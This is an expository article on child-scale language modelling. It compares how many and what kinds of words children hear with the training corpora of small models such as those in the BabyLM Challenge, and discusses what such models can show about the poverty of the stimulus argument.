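# Training small language models on child-directed corpora to compare their generalisation with that of human learners

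## Why models and children cannot be compared without matching their data

In child-scale language modelling, a method in computational linguistics and developmental psychology, researchers train small language models from scratch on about as many words as a child hears, some of them from transcripts of adults talking to children. They then test which regularities of the language the models have learned. Their aim is to find out how much of a grammar a person could work out from the speech around them, and how much the person must bring to the task. The very large models behind commercial chatbots are a poor guide to this, because developers train them on at least ten thousand times as many words as a young child hears.

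### Prediction, tokens and generalisation

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. Researchers set the weights at random, so the program's early output is nonsense. They then train the network to predict how sentences will continue, one word at a time (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

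At each position in the training text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, so a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits and a probability of 1/1024 gives 10. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Over many such steps the average loss falls, and the weights come to reflect regularities that help to lower it, such as the agreement of plural subjects with plural verbs, without anyone supplying a definition of a verb. Psycholinguists call the same quantity the surprisal of a word and use it to predict reading times. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work.

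GPT models process text from left to right, while others, such as BERT, learn to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, doubt that these "masked" models suit the study of children, who have to produce sentences as well as complete them.

A language model predicts tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or pieces of words, so "unhelpful" might count as three. A text therefore has more tokens than words, and 100 million tokens is somewhat less text than 100 million words. This difference is small compared with the data gap between children and large models, but it can matter when comparing two small corpora of similar size.

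Generalisation is correct behaviour on sentences, or on words in contexts, that the training data did not contain. A child who has heard "the dog sleeps" and "the cats play" can say "the cats sleep" without having heard it. To test this in a model, researchers measure its predictions on text held out of training, or use minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence differ in one respect. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. But a pass counts as generalisation only if the experimenter has some idea of what was in the training text.

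### The data gap

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts a rough upper bound on the language around a child at a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. For children in environments with little talk, the estimate is a tenth of that, about 6 million. Even a 20-year-old who reads a great deal would have met only about 400 million words. GPT-3, the 2020 model used for comparison, had a training set of 500 billion tokens. The gap has since grown. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early development with 1 to 10 trillion for many current large models, a ratio of between ten thousand and a million.

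*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) converts the sizes of training sets into years of listening, assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day and that one token is roughly one word. Four of its conversions follow. CHILDES is an archive of transcribed conversations with children, and the BabyLM corpus is a child-sized collection of speech and simple text.

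| Model | Training text | Equivalent human exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on CHILDES | 8.6 million tokens | 10 months |
| Model trained on the BabyLM corpus | 100 million tokens | 9 years |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion tokens | 730 years |
| LLaMA-3.2-3b | about 9 trillion tokens | 821,250 years |

The number of years depends heavily on the assumed number of words per day. At Frank's lower bound of 100,000 words a month, the nine years in the second row become more than eighty.

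Frank restated the contrast to *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). He said that toddlers start producing sentences after some 10 to 30 million words, whereas if you train GPT-2 on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". He was describing the text such a model generates. Small models do much better on minimal pairs, where Wilcox and colleagues found that the best of those trained on 100 million words or fewer came within a few percentage points of people. So the size of a child's advantage depends on the test as well as on the word count.

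One case shows how a difference in training data can spoil a comparison. In the phrase "the film that Ann bought and Ben watched", the film is the object of both verbs, and each verb is followed by a gap where its object would normally stand. English does not allow a speaker to fill only the second gap, as in "the film that Ann bought and Ben watched television". Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on sentences with two linked gaps, and counted a success whenever the grammatical version had the higher probability, however small the margin. All the models except LLaMA mostly gave the higher probability to the ungrammatical version. LLaMA's result does not show that a child could learn the pattern without inborn help, because LLaMA had hundreds of thousands of years' worth of text. If, for illustration, such a phrase turned up once in a million words, a child who had heard 30 million words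 would have met it thirty times, while LLaMA's training text would have contained it about nine million times.

Large corpora have a second defect that word counts don't show. Wilcox and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that text scraped from the internet includes linguistics textbooks and articles, which discuss the constructions being tested and print the key examples. Companies often keep their corpora secret, so outsiders cannot check. Wilcox and colleagues argue that a model's success bears on what children could learn only if the model saw no more examples of the construction than a human learner typically does. This is a minimum requirement, and a model trained on trillions of words of undocumented text cannot meet it.

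### Amount and kind

A researcher who wants to close the gap between a model's data and a child's has to match both scale, the amount of language, and realism, which covers who is speaking, to whom, about what, and whether in speech or writing. As Feng and Frank point out, two learners can receive the same number of words but very different language.

Training data can easily match the amount of language a child encounters without matching the kind. In a 2021 study surveyed by Bazin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 1, 10 and 100 million words of Wikipedia and self-published books. The largest corpus contained about as many words as a child encounters by the start of adolescence, but it included no transcribed speech. Even in competitions that limit training data to a child-sized amount, a winning entry in 2025 used no child-directed speech.

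A corpus can resemble a child's input in kind and still differ from it in quantity. Transcripts of real family conversation are the most faithful record available, but there are too few of them, and nobody has a complete transcript of what one child heard in five years. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, took 4 million words of their 10-million-word corpus from the CHILDES transcripts, and only 9 million of their 50-million-word one. The rest was subtitles, adult conversation and simple written text. At the other extreme, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, filtered web text down to the American elementary-school curriculum and trained models on the remaining 88 billion tokens. The content is limited to what a fifth-grader would have studied, but it is written prose, and there is about a thousand times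 as much of it as a child of that age has heard.

Even when researchers choose the words carefully, a model's training still differs from a child's experience. A child hears a continuous stream of sound in a room full of things and people, while a model gets text already divided into words. Wilcox and colleagues judge that these divisions don't help models enough to discredit tests of grammar, and they note that models are also at a disadvantage because they cannot talk back to anyone during training. The words a child hears are also not all equally useful for learning language. In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, Frank estimated that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words, but added that parents' discussions of the credit card bill teach a child little language.

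### The poverty of the stimulus

Researchers match a model's training data to children's input because of the poverty of the stimulus argument, which the linguist Noam Chomsky put forward in the 1960s. He argued that this input is too sparse to determine the grammar children acquire, so some of the constraints on that grammar must be innate.

The usual example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The girl can swim" into "Can the girl swim?", a speaker moves the auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front. Two rules fit this example equally well. A linear rule, based on word order, moves the first auxiliary, while a hierarchical rule, based on phrase structure, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. From "The girl who is waiting can swim", the hierarchical rule produces "Can the girl who is waiting swim?", but the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Is the girl who waiting can swim?"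 Children settle on the hierarchical rule and apply it consistently by about age four and a half.

Yang and colleagues set out the general argument as follows. A learner has to find the correct generalisation, *h*₀, among the candidates *H* = {*h*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ}. The input is finite and noisy, and does not rule out most of the rival candidates. Parents rarely tell children that a sentence is wrong, and examples that directly support *h*₀ may be very rare or missing. Children still arrive at *h*₀. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do that, so the conclusion is that children have language-specific biases that steer them to *h*₀.

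Nativists, who accept the conclusion, want to explain why children reach this outcome so quickly and uniformly. Children do not seem to try the linear rule and abandon it later. Ziv and colleagues, who are nativists, add that almost every language linguists have studied closely has rules over hierarchical structure. On their account, children are born with representations and learning biases that favour such rules, and in some theories the linear rule cannot be stated at all. That would explain both how children acquire English and why languages resemble one another.

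On the usage-based view, children build up grammar from the particular utterances they hear, using general abilities such as keeping track of which words occur together and working out what a speaker means. They learn by doing things with other people. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* quotes the psycholinguist Caroline Rowland as saying that AI systems process data, "but children really live it". In the usage-based view, the input is rich enough that a learner who uses all of it needs no inborn blueprint for grammar.

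Much of the dispute is about the second step, the claim that the evidence children hear is poor. Legate and Yang estimated in 2002 that the deciding questions make up less than 0.1 per cent of the sentences in child-directed speech; Yang and colleagues counted 0.22 per cent. Whether that is too few depends on how much speech a child hears. Ten million words, at five words to a sentence, would include 2,000 such questions at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Evidence can also be indirect. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, showed that models can learn a rare construction, such as "a beautiful five days", from more common ones related to it. If children can do the same, a count of direct examples understates the evidence they have. As *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts, defenders of the argument have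 replied that the yes/no question was only an example for a general audience, so answering it would not answer the other cases.

Language models are relevant to the fourth step of the argument. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the hierarchical rule from what a child hears, then a general-purpose procedure can learn it. Wilcox and colleagues call such a result an existence proof, which shows that the rule can be learned this way but not that children learn it this way. Results from a network trained on trillions of words do not bear on this step, because its input was not as limited as a child's.

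### From word counts to BabyLM

The first neural networks were models of the mind. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a network, an ancestor of today's language models, to predict the next word in short artificial sentences. In 2001, he and John Lewis trained a similar network on sentences made to resemble speech to children and tested it on yes/no questions.

An n-gram model predicts a word from counts of short word sequences, in the simplest case pairs. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen reported that n-gram models built from child-directed speech gave correct yes/no questions a higher probability than incorrect ones, which seemed to seriously weaken Chomsky's example. Three years later Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues found that the models had succeeded because of frequent word pairs. "Is the boy who is hungry leaving?" contains the very common pair "who is", while the incorrect version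 contains the rare pair "who hungry". The models' success did not extend to other types of question. Researchers have used n-gram models as a control ever since, because when one scores as well as a neural network on a test, the result is not evidence that the network learned anything about structure.

In the Stanford interview, Frank looked back on much of this early work as "really cool" but called the models "not very capable". From the 2010s onward, larger networks and much larger corpora made models capable, but the work lost its connection to childhood. That connection returned in 2021, when Philip Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa, a small masked model, on child-directed speech and tested it on minimal pairs written with simple vocabulary. In 2023, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues returned to the old problem of yes/no questions in *How poor is the stimulus?*, testing modern networks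 trained on child-directed speech. The first BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, took place the same year. Its fourth edition, in 2026, has a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together.

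## How many words children hear

The BabyLM competition limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) says that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, citing a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. That study analysed no recordings of children older than four. The figure for 13-year-olds comes from multiplying a daily count, so it depends on how researchers measured the speech, how many hours a day they assumed, and which words they counted.

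### Measuring a day of speech

The older method is to visit families and transcribe what they say. In the study that made the subject famous, Hart and Risley's team recorded 42 families for an hour a month over three years, then spent four more years transcribing and coding the 1,300 hours of tape. According to Scientific American, they concluded that children whose families were on welfare heard 1,500 fewer words an hour than the children of professional parents. At 14 hours a day, that difference comes to about 7.7 million words a year, or about 30 million by age four.

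A transcript records the words and usually shows who was speaking to whom, but an hour of recording a month covers about a quarter of one per cent of a child's waking time. Hart and Risley's team usually visited in the early evening, when families talk a good deal, and applied that rate to the whole day. Parents may also talk more when an observer is present.

Daylong recorders avoid most of these problems. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method, whose main promise is to capture a child's ordinary day with little observer bias. In the most widely used system, LENA (Language Environment Analysis), the child wears a small recorder in a chest pocket for 12 to 16 hours. Software divides the sound into stretches and assigns each to one of eight categories: a woman, a man, the child wearing the recorder, another child, overlapping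 speech, television or other electronic media, noise, or silence. When several sounds occur together, it labels the stretch by the dominant one (*Growing Up in a Digital World*).

LENA detects consonants and vowels in the stretches of clear adult speech and uses a statistical formula to estimate how many words they contain, without recognising the words themselves. This estimate, the adult word count, covers speech within about ten feet of the child. It leaves out television, and it counts a mother's words the same whether she is talking to her baby or on the phone.

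The LENA Foundation, which developed the system, compared it with human transcribers on 70 hours of recordings. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* reports that the two agreed on 82 per cent of adult speech and that the software's word count was on average only 2 per cent below the human one. The counts can still differ more on individual recordings. *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* cites a correlation of 0.73 between automatic and human counts in Mandarin, so one explains only about half the variation in the other. Most of the errors arise when the software labels adult speech as overlap or noise and drops it. It therefore probably misses more words in homes where several people talk at once than in quiet ones.

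Many researchers now combine the two methods by recording whole days and transcribing random clips. Annotators transcribed such clips for 69 children in ACLEW, which contains recordings from speakers of North American and British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and Yélî Dnye (spoken on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea). For most of the children, they transcribed half an hour of sound. They also marked who each utterance was addressed to, which is hard to judge from sound alone. When a second person repeated the work, agreement on the addressee ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 across the collections in ACLEW, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

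A day's recording may not be typical, even if it is transcribed perfectly. In the study by Gilkerson and colleagues, 52 families recorded on two consecutive days, and the average adult word count fell by 12 per cent from the first day to the second. Counts taken a month apart for the same family correlated at only 0.44.

### From a daily count to a training budget

Gilkerson and colleagues recorded 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area between 2006 and 2009. The children were between two months and four years old, and each family made a daylong recording about once a month, some for six months and some for more than three years. Their final analysis covered 3,213 recordings, each cut to 12 hours. The LENA Foundation's *Natural Language Study* (2008) had already used recordings from the project to set norms for the LENA system.

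The children heard an average of 12,709 adult words a day, with a standard deviation of 4,274 between families. Parents spoke roughly a fifth more words around babies of two to four months than around older children, but from five months to four years the count barely changed with age. It is therefore reasonable to estimate the total a young child has heard by multiplying the daily average by the number of days, though doing this for a school-age child is an extrapolation.

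Studies differ on both the hourly rate and the length of the day. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews 13 studies of young children at home, whose averages range from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. In *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment*, the infants' recordings averaged 15.4 hours, but only 9.1 after the researchers removed naps. Older children sleep less, and Hart and Risley assumed a 14-hour day.

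The calculation is words per hour × hours per day × 365 × age in years. The table applies it to the lowest rate with a 9-hour day, the Denver average with the 12 hours recorded, and the highest rate with a 14-hour day.

| | Low | Denver average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 972 | 1,059 | 2,729 |
| Hours per day | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Words per day | 8,748 | 12,709 | 38,206 |
| Total by age 2 | 6.4 million | 9.3 million | 27.9 million |
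| Total by age 5 | 16.0 million | 23.2 million | 69.7 million |
| Total by age 12 | 38.3 million | 55.7 million | 167.3 million |
| Age at 10 million words | 3 years 2 months | 2 years 2 months | 9 months |
| Age at 100 million words | 31 years | 22 years | 7 years |

The low and high columns are both somewhat extreme. The low column may subtract naps twice, because it combines the lowest hourly rate with waking hours only, and some of the hourly rates come from recordings that ran through naps. The high column may be inflated because some studies recorded for as little as ten minutes at a time, and short sessions tend to be recorded when people are talking.

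The 10-million-word budget matches what a child hearing the Denver average has heard just after turning two. Mueller and colleagues are right that a 13-year-old has heard less than the 100-million-word budget, since the Denver average gives 60 million by that age. To reach 100 million by 13, a child would have to hear about 21,000 words a day, two standard deviations above the Denver mean, so the larger budget is an upper limit for early adolescence. Ziv and colleagues estimated that the BabyLM corpus represents nine years of listening, but they assumed a daily count more than twice the Denver average.

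Frank's bounds of 100,000 and one million words a month lie on either side of the Denver average of about 390,000. He bases the upper bound partly on a project that recorded one child's home, and the lower bound on a study of North American babies. At these rates, a child would take anywhere from ten months to more than eight years to hear 10 million words.

Reading adds to the number of words older children take in. Frank assumes that a keen reader gets through two or three 100,000-word books a week, which he rounds to ten million words a year, twice what the average Denver child hears from adults. A 12-year-old who had read at that rate for four years would have read 40 million words and heard 56 million, nearly reaching the larger budget. Few 12-year-olds read that much, and a five-year-old learning the grammar of questions has usually read nothing.

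These uncertainties matter much less for large models. A child would need 72,000 years to hear one trillion words at the high rate, 216,000 at the Denver rate and 313,000 at the low one, and a trillion words is at the lower end of the range for current systems' training sets. At the Denver rate, hearing LLaMA-3.2's training text would take 1.9 million years, more than twice what Ziv and colleagues calculated. The low and high estimates of a child's exposure differ by a factor of about four, while large models train on at least ten thousand times as many words as a child hears. For a model trained on 10 million words, however, that factor of four is the difference between matching a baby's exposure and matching a three-year-old's.

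### Which words to count

All the totals so far include any clear adult speech near the child. Much of it is not meant for the child, and some researchers doubt that it should count.

Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow found that about 60 per cent of the utterances around toddlers in Chicago were directed to the child. Applying that share to the Denver average reduces the total at age five from 23 million words to about 14 million. The ACLEW annotators, who measured time instead of words, found that people spoke to the child for an average of 3.66 minutes an hour. Assuming 150 words a minute and a 12-hour day, this gives 12 million words by age five. On these estimates, the 10-million-word budget matches the speech directed to a child by about age four, rather than age two.

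Children outside industrial societies can be spoken to far less. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, studied the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. They used observations by anthropologists who sat with households in six villages in the 2000s and noted, every half hour, what each person present was doing. The anthropologists were recording all kinds of activity, so the villagers had little reason to change how they talked to children. Someone was talking to the baby in 18 of 1,546 observations of babies under one, or 0.7 minutes an hour. Children were spoken to for less than one minute an hour until the age of four, while other people present at the same times were spoken to for about four minutes an hour.

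The method probably gives a lower figure than others would, because observers noted only what was happening at that instant, recorded at most two activities per person, and did not count speech to a group as speech to the child. In earlier studies, observers watched for any vocalisation within five seconds and found 6 minutes an hour for working-class infants in Boston, 10 for middle-class ones, and 6 among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. Cristia and colleagues do not think the numbers are comparable enough to rank the cultures exactly. They are most confident that people in Tsimane villages spoke much less to small children than to one another.

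Tsimane children still hear a lot of speech. On average they have eight people around them and hear conversation for about ten minutes an hour, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition in children* (2017). At 150 words a minute and 12 hours a day, that amounts to 33 million words by the age of five, more than the Denver average. One-to-one speech alone, at 0.7 minutes an hour, amounts to 2.3 million words by the same age, and a child would need almost 22 years to hear 10 million words this way.

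The choice between these totals depends on what children learn from speech they overhear. In 2013 Weisleder and Fernald recorded 29 children aged 19 months from low-income, Spanish-speaking families. Children who heard more speech directed to them had larger vocabularies and recognised words faster, but the amount of speech between adults made no detectable difference. Cristia and colleagues cite this and other results in which directed speech predicts vocabulary better than overheard speech.

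There is also evidence that children learn from speech not addressed to them. In experiments, children have learned new words from conversations they took no part in. Casillas and colleagues found that Tseltal and Rossel Island children, whom adults address fairly seldom, reach the early milestones of speech at about the same ages as children elsewhere. If children learned only from directed speech, these children would be managing with a small fraction of the speech a child in Chicago needs. Most of the studies that favour directed speech measure vocabulary, so they provide little evidence on whether overheard sentences help a child learn grammar.

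The choice of estimate affects the argument about yes/no questions. At Legate and Yang's rate, a child who heard 2.3 million words of English by the age of five would have heard at most 460 of the deciding questions. A child who heard 33 million would have heard up to 6,600, if adults used such questions as often with each other as with children.

The LENA count also leaves out other children's speech. *Beyond adult speech* (Bulgarelli, 2026) argues that theories of language development should include it, since children around the world spend much of their time with siblings and peers. In Shneidman's recordings, other children produced 8 per cent of the sentences around American 14-month-olds and 60 per cent of those around Mayan 13-month-olds. Adding this speech would raise the Denver total by less than a tenth but more than double a count of adult speech in the Mayan village.

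Counting faint and overlapping speech makes an even larger difference. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, analysed daylong recordings of 24 Tsimane children. They first counted only near and clear speech. When they added overlapping, background and non-linguistic vocalisations, the estimate of total input quadrupled. Some of the added sound contains no words, so a word count would grow by less. It is also unclear how much a child can make out when two people talk at once across a yard.

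Word counts depend on whether television is included. LENA detects it and leaves it out. A child who watched an hour a day, with people talking for half of it at 150 words a minute, would hear another 8 million words by the age of five, adding about a third to the Denver total. The count cited for the BabyLM budget excludes television, although the BabyLM corpus contains millions of words of film and television subtitles.

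Books that a parent reads aloud need no such adjustment, because the recorder picks up the parent's voice like any other adult speech. A 500-word picture book every day would supply about 900,000 words by the age of five, or 4 per cent of the Denver total. The effect on grammar might be larger than that share suggests, because written text contains words and complex sentences that are uncommon in conversation.

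### Differences between families and cultures

The number of words young children hear varies widely between families. In 321 home recordings of children aged two to four, daily adult word counts ranged across families from 3,177 to 45,478, with a mean of about 18,000. If the lowest and highest rates held for five years, the totals would be 5.8 million and 83 million words. The gap between the most and least talkative 2 per cent of Denver families, scaled to a 14-hour day, is 30 million words by the age of four. Hart and Risley reported the same gap between professional families and families on welfare, but in Denver it appears only between the extremes of the whole sample.

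Social class explains much less of the variation than their study suggested. The Denver children whose mothers had a college degree heard 24 per cent more adult words than the rest, and the three groups with less education hardly differed from one another. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, pooled more than 40,000 hours of LENA recordings from 12 countries, of children aged two months to four years. A mother's education did not reliably predict how much adults talked near the child or how much the child vocalised. For every 100 additional adult vocalisations an hour, children produced 27 more of their own. This is a correlation, and it may arise because talkative parents have talkative children.

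Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Bergelson and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which social class correlated at 0.34 with speech directed to infants and at 0.09 with all the speech around them. Their own recordings could not separate speech directed to infants from other speech. They also counted bursts of speech instead of words, so their results cannot be used to set the number of words a model is trained on. In Neuroscience News' *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, Bergelson calls the approach "coarse-grained" and describes the counts as an algorithm's estimate.

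Bergelson et al. (2019) found that in North American homes, the share of speech directed to the child rises with age because adults talk less to one another near older children. A single figure for the average child's input doesn't show this change either.

Children in both quiet and talkative homes normally acquire the grammar of their language, so a test of the poverty of the stimulus argument has to allow for the child who hears least. A model that needs 50 million words to learn the rule for yes/no questions does not show that a general-purpose learner could find the rule in 6 million, which is roughly what the child in the quietest of those 321 recordings would hear by the age of five. The 10-million-word budget is also more than that child would hear by that age.

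## What goes into a child-sized corpus

Once the corpus size is set at 10 or 100 million words, researchers must choose which words to use. For speech to children, almost all of them use the Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES), an archive that Brian MacWhinney and Catherine Snow founded in 1984 so that people who had recorded and transcribed families could share the results. Before that, Roger Brown's well-known transcripts of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, circulated in twelve paper copies. By 2024, according to *Four Decades of Open Language Science* (Kempe, Brooks and Gillis, 2024), the archive held 436 donated collections, with 74 million words from 16,382 children and their caregivers in 48 languages.

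A Stanford laboratory maintains childes-db, a searchable version of the CHILDES archive. Its 2026 release has 24 per cent more utterances than before and contains 89 million tokens. That total includes every language and both children's and adults' speech, but it is still smaller than the larger BabyLM budget.

### From recording to training file

Most CHILDES recordings are of a child under five playing, eating or looking at a book with a family member. Transcribers type out the speech in a standard format. Lines at the top of the file give the child's age, the date and often the situation. Below them, each utterance has its own line, starting with a code for the speaker. Extra lines can hold grammatical labels, pronunciations or gestures.

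Transcription is slow, so even a large project yields few words. MacWhinney (2023) reported in *2023 CHILDES updates* that automatic speech recognition had cut the work to about four hours per hour of recording. The software is more than 95 per cent accurate on adult speech, good enough for a first draft, but it has trouble with young children and overlapping speakers. Quick (2025), in *New German-English corpus available*, announced transcripts of 211 hours with one bilingual child between the ages of two and nearly four. They contain 120,511 utterances by the people around the child. At four words each, that is about half a million words, less than the average child in the Denver recordings heard in six weeks.

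The researcher then chooses among the collections. Besides ordinary conversation, the archive has five million words of talk between caregivers and children with conditions such as autism, Down's syndrome or hearing loss. It also has collections in which children tell a story from a picture book and do most of the talking.

In ordinary conversation, children learning a single language produce 31 per cent of the words. A child's own words are not input, so a strict simulation would leave them out. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) kept them in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* because the adults' side of a conversation makes little sense alone. They labelled each utterance with its speaker, and their models predicted text less well without the labels. Bazin and colleagues point out that other researchers also keep the children's words but call the whole corpus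 child-directed speech. If a corpus is described as containing "29 per cent child-directed speech" from CHILDES, children may have spoken nearly a third of that portion.

Cleaning turns the transcripts into plain text. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) built *BabyBabelLM*, a collection of child-sized corpora in 45 languages. They removed linguistic labels from transcripts, timestamps and stage directions from subtitles, and passages in the wrong language. Some oddities remain, such as words that transcribers spelled as the toddler said them ("wadda" for "water"), which make the vocabulary look larger than it is.

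The corpus also needs checking for harmful content. In 2025, entrants to the BabyLM competition found that models trained on its official corpus could produce hate speech. A later analysis found more toxic and hateful sentences in that corpus than in the training text of BERT, a much larger model. The organisers released a cleaned version for 2026 (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

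The files record each child's age, so researchers can order the conversations from the youngest child to the oldest. Feng and colleagues did this, split the ordered data into five blocks and trained on each in turn. The order covers a narrow stretch of childhood, since about 90 per cent of the English data comes from children aged two to five.

Finally, the researcher sets some text aside to measure prediction. Feng and colleagues trained on about 24.5 million words of English CHILDES and held out 4.5 million. If the split is by conversation, the same family can appear on both sides, with the same names, toys and phrases, which makes the held-out text easier to predict than text from a new family would be. Splitting by child avoids this if the files identify the children correctly. The 2026 release of childes-db corrected some of these identities.

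### Speech to a child beside encyclopedia prose

Kempe and colleagues reprint part of a transcript from August 1980, in which MacWhinney talks to his son Ross, aged two years and seven months. A boy called Mark is making a pie of his breakfast. MacWhinney remarks on the mess and asks "isn't that nice Mark", and Ross answers "that's nice". MacWhinney then says "that's real nice" and "he's making a beautiful mess", and asks "what's he doing". Ross repeats that Mark is making a mess and says it is "not nice".

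The excerpt has 31 words in nine utterances. Wikipedia's article on the archive, *CHILDES*, opens with a single 31-word sentence, which begins "The Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES) is a corpus established in 1984" and then gives the founders and the purpose.

The breakfast conversation contains 19 different words, and the encyclopedia sentence contains 28. In the conversation, "nice" occurs four times and "mess" three times, always about something that father and son can both see. Two of the father's five utterances are questions. The encyclopedia sentence is a statement, and it includes words that a two-year-old doesn't need, such as "repository" and "acquisition".

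Larger samples show the same contrast. In English CHILDES the average utterance is about four words long. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) sorted utterances from several kinds of real conversation by grammatical type, counting children and adults together. In talk with children up to three, 46 per cent of utterances were fragments with no predicate, such as "yeah" or "not nice". Another 15 per cent were questions, against 6 per cent in conversations between adults. Only 9 per cent contained two or more predicates. The questions that distinguish the linear rule from the hierarchical one, such as "Can the girl who is waiting swim?", have two predicates, so they can only come from that 9 per cent.

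### The main corpora

Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained BabyBERTa, a small language model, on 5 million words, ordered by the children's age and meant to simulate the input of children between one and six. The selection resembles a young child's input in kind, but the average Denver child hears more than four times as many words in five years.

English CHILDES contains about 29 million words, including speaker labels and other notes, in some 11,000 conversations. If adults produce the usual 69 per cent, they account for at most 20 million words, about four years of listening at the Denver rate. Corpus builders have to add other material to reach 100 million words. The table shows what the BabyLM organisers put into the cleaned 2026 version of their larger corpus.

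| Source | Words (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 28.4 | 29% |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books | 25.5 | 26% |
| OpenSubtitles (film and television subtitles) | 21.8 | 22% |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15.3 | 15% |
| Adult conversation from the British National Corpus | 7.6 | 8% |
| Switchboard (adult telephone conversation) | 0.2 | under 1% |

The organisers have used this recipe since 2024. The 2023 corpus had much less CHILDES, and published descriptions of the change seem to disagree. Jumelet and colleagues put the child-oriented share at 39 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. Bazin and colleagues count transcribed speech, which rose only from 56 to 58 per cent, although child-directed speech rose from 11 to 29 per cent. The 2024 figures differ because the two counts include different parts of the corpus. In the table, CHILDES, the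 children's stories and Simple Wikipedia add up to 70 per cent, while CHILDES, the subtitles and the adult conversations add up to just under 59 per cent.

Entrants may also replace the official text. The 2024 winners mixed equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing generated by a language model. Transcribed speech made up about 19 per cent of the mixture, including the roughly 10 per cent that was child-directed.

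BabyBabelLM extends the method to 45 languages in three tiers. Nine languages have the equivalent of about 100 million English tokens, fifteen have 10 million, and twenty-one have 1 million. The same content takes different numbers of words and bytes in different languages, so Jumelet and colleagues scale each target by the number of bytes the language needs relative to English. Bulgarian needs 1.8 times as many, so its corpus takes up 981 megabytes, compared with 539 for English.

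Each corpus starts with whatever text suited children, such as transcripts, schoolbooks, children's books and news for children. It is then padded to its target size, mostly with subtitles, and categories such as crime and horror are left out. In English, the padding is 21 million of the 99 million tokens. In French, it is 101 million of 127 million, and only 6 million tokens are transcribed speech. In sixteen of the languages, the only child-oriented text comes from general multilingual sources.

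The transcribed speech in BabyBabelLM includes more than family conversation. The Chinese corpus has transcripts of YouTube videos and podcasts, on the grounds that a child might hear such speech. The Dutch corpus is only 3 per cent transcribed speech and contains 25 years of secondary-school examinations for pupils aged 15 to 18. The multilingual track of the 2026 BabyLM competition uses the Dutch, Chinese and English corpora, so differences in a model's scores between languages partly reflect differences in the kind of text.

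### Synthetic conversations

Because transcripts are scarce, some researchers have a large language model write the conversations. Feng and colleagues built TinyDialogues by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 to write conversations around a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15. Each prompt named possible other speakers, such as a mother, teacher or babysitter, and included words that children of that age know. TinyDialogues has about 29 million words, to match English CHILDES. But its utterances average 13 words and mothers do 8 per cent of the talking, compared with four words and 46 per cent in CHILDES.

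Bunzeck and Padovani compared the synthetic conversations in TinyDialogues with real ones. Both had a similar variety of words, and in both the words became more abstract as the children got older. Sentence structure was very different, as the percentages of utterances in the next table show.

| | Fragments | Questions | Two or more predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, children up to 3 | 46 | 15 | 9 |
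| Real, children over 3 | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| Real, adults | 38 | 6 | 25 |
| TinyDialogues, age 2 | 30 | 6 | 51 |
| TinyDialogues, age 5 | 5 | 18 | 66 |
| TinyDialogues, age 15 | 1 | 13 | 83 |

The ages do not match perfectly, since Bunzeck and Padovani compared the ten-year-olds with classroom lessons and the fifteen-year-olds with adults. But a better match would not close the gap, because every sample of real speech, including the lessons, had at least 31 per cent fragments and at most 27 per cent complex utterances.

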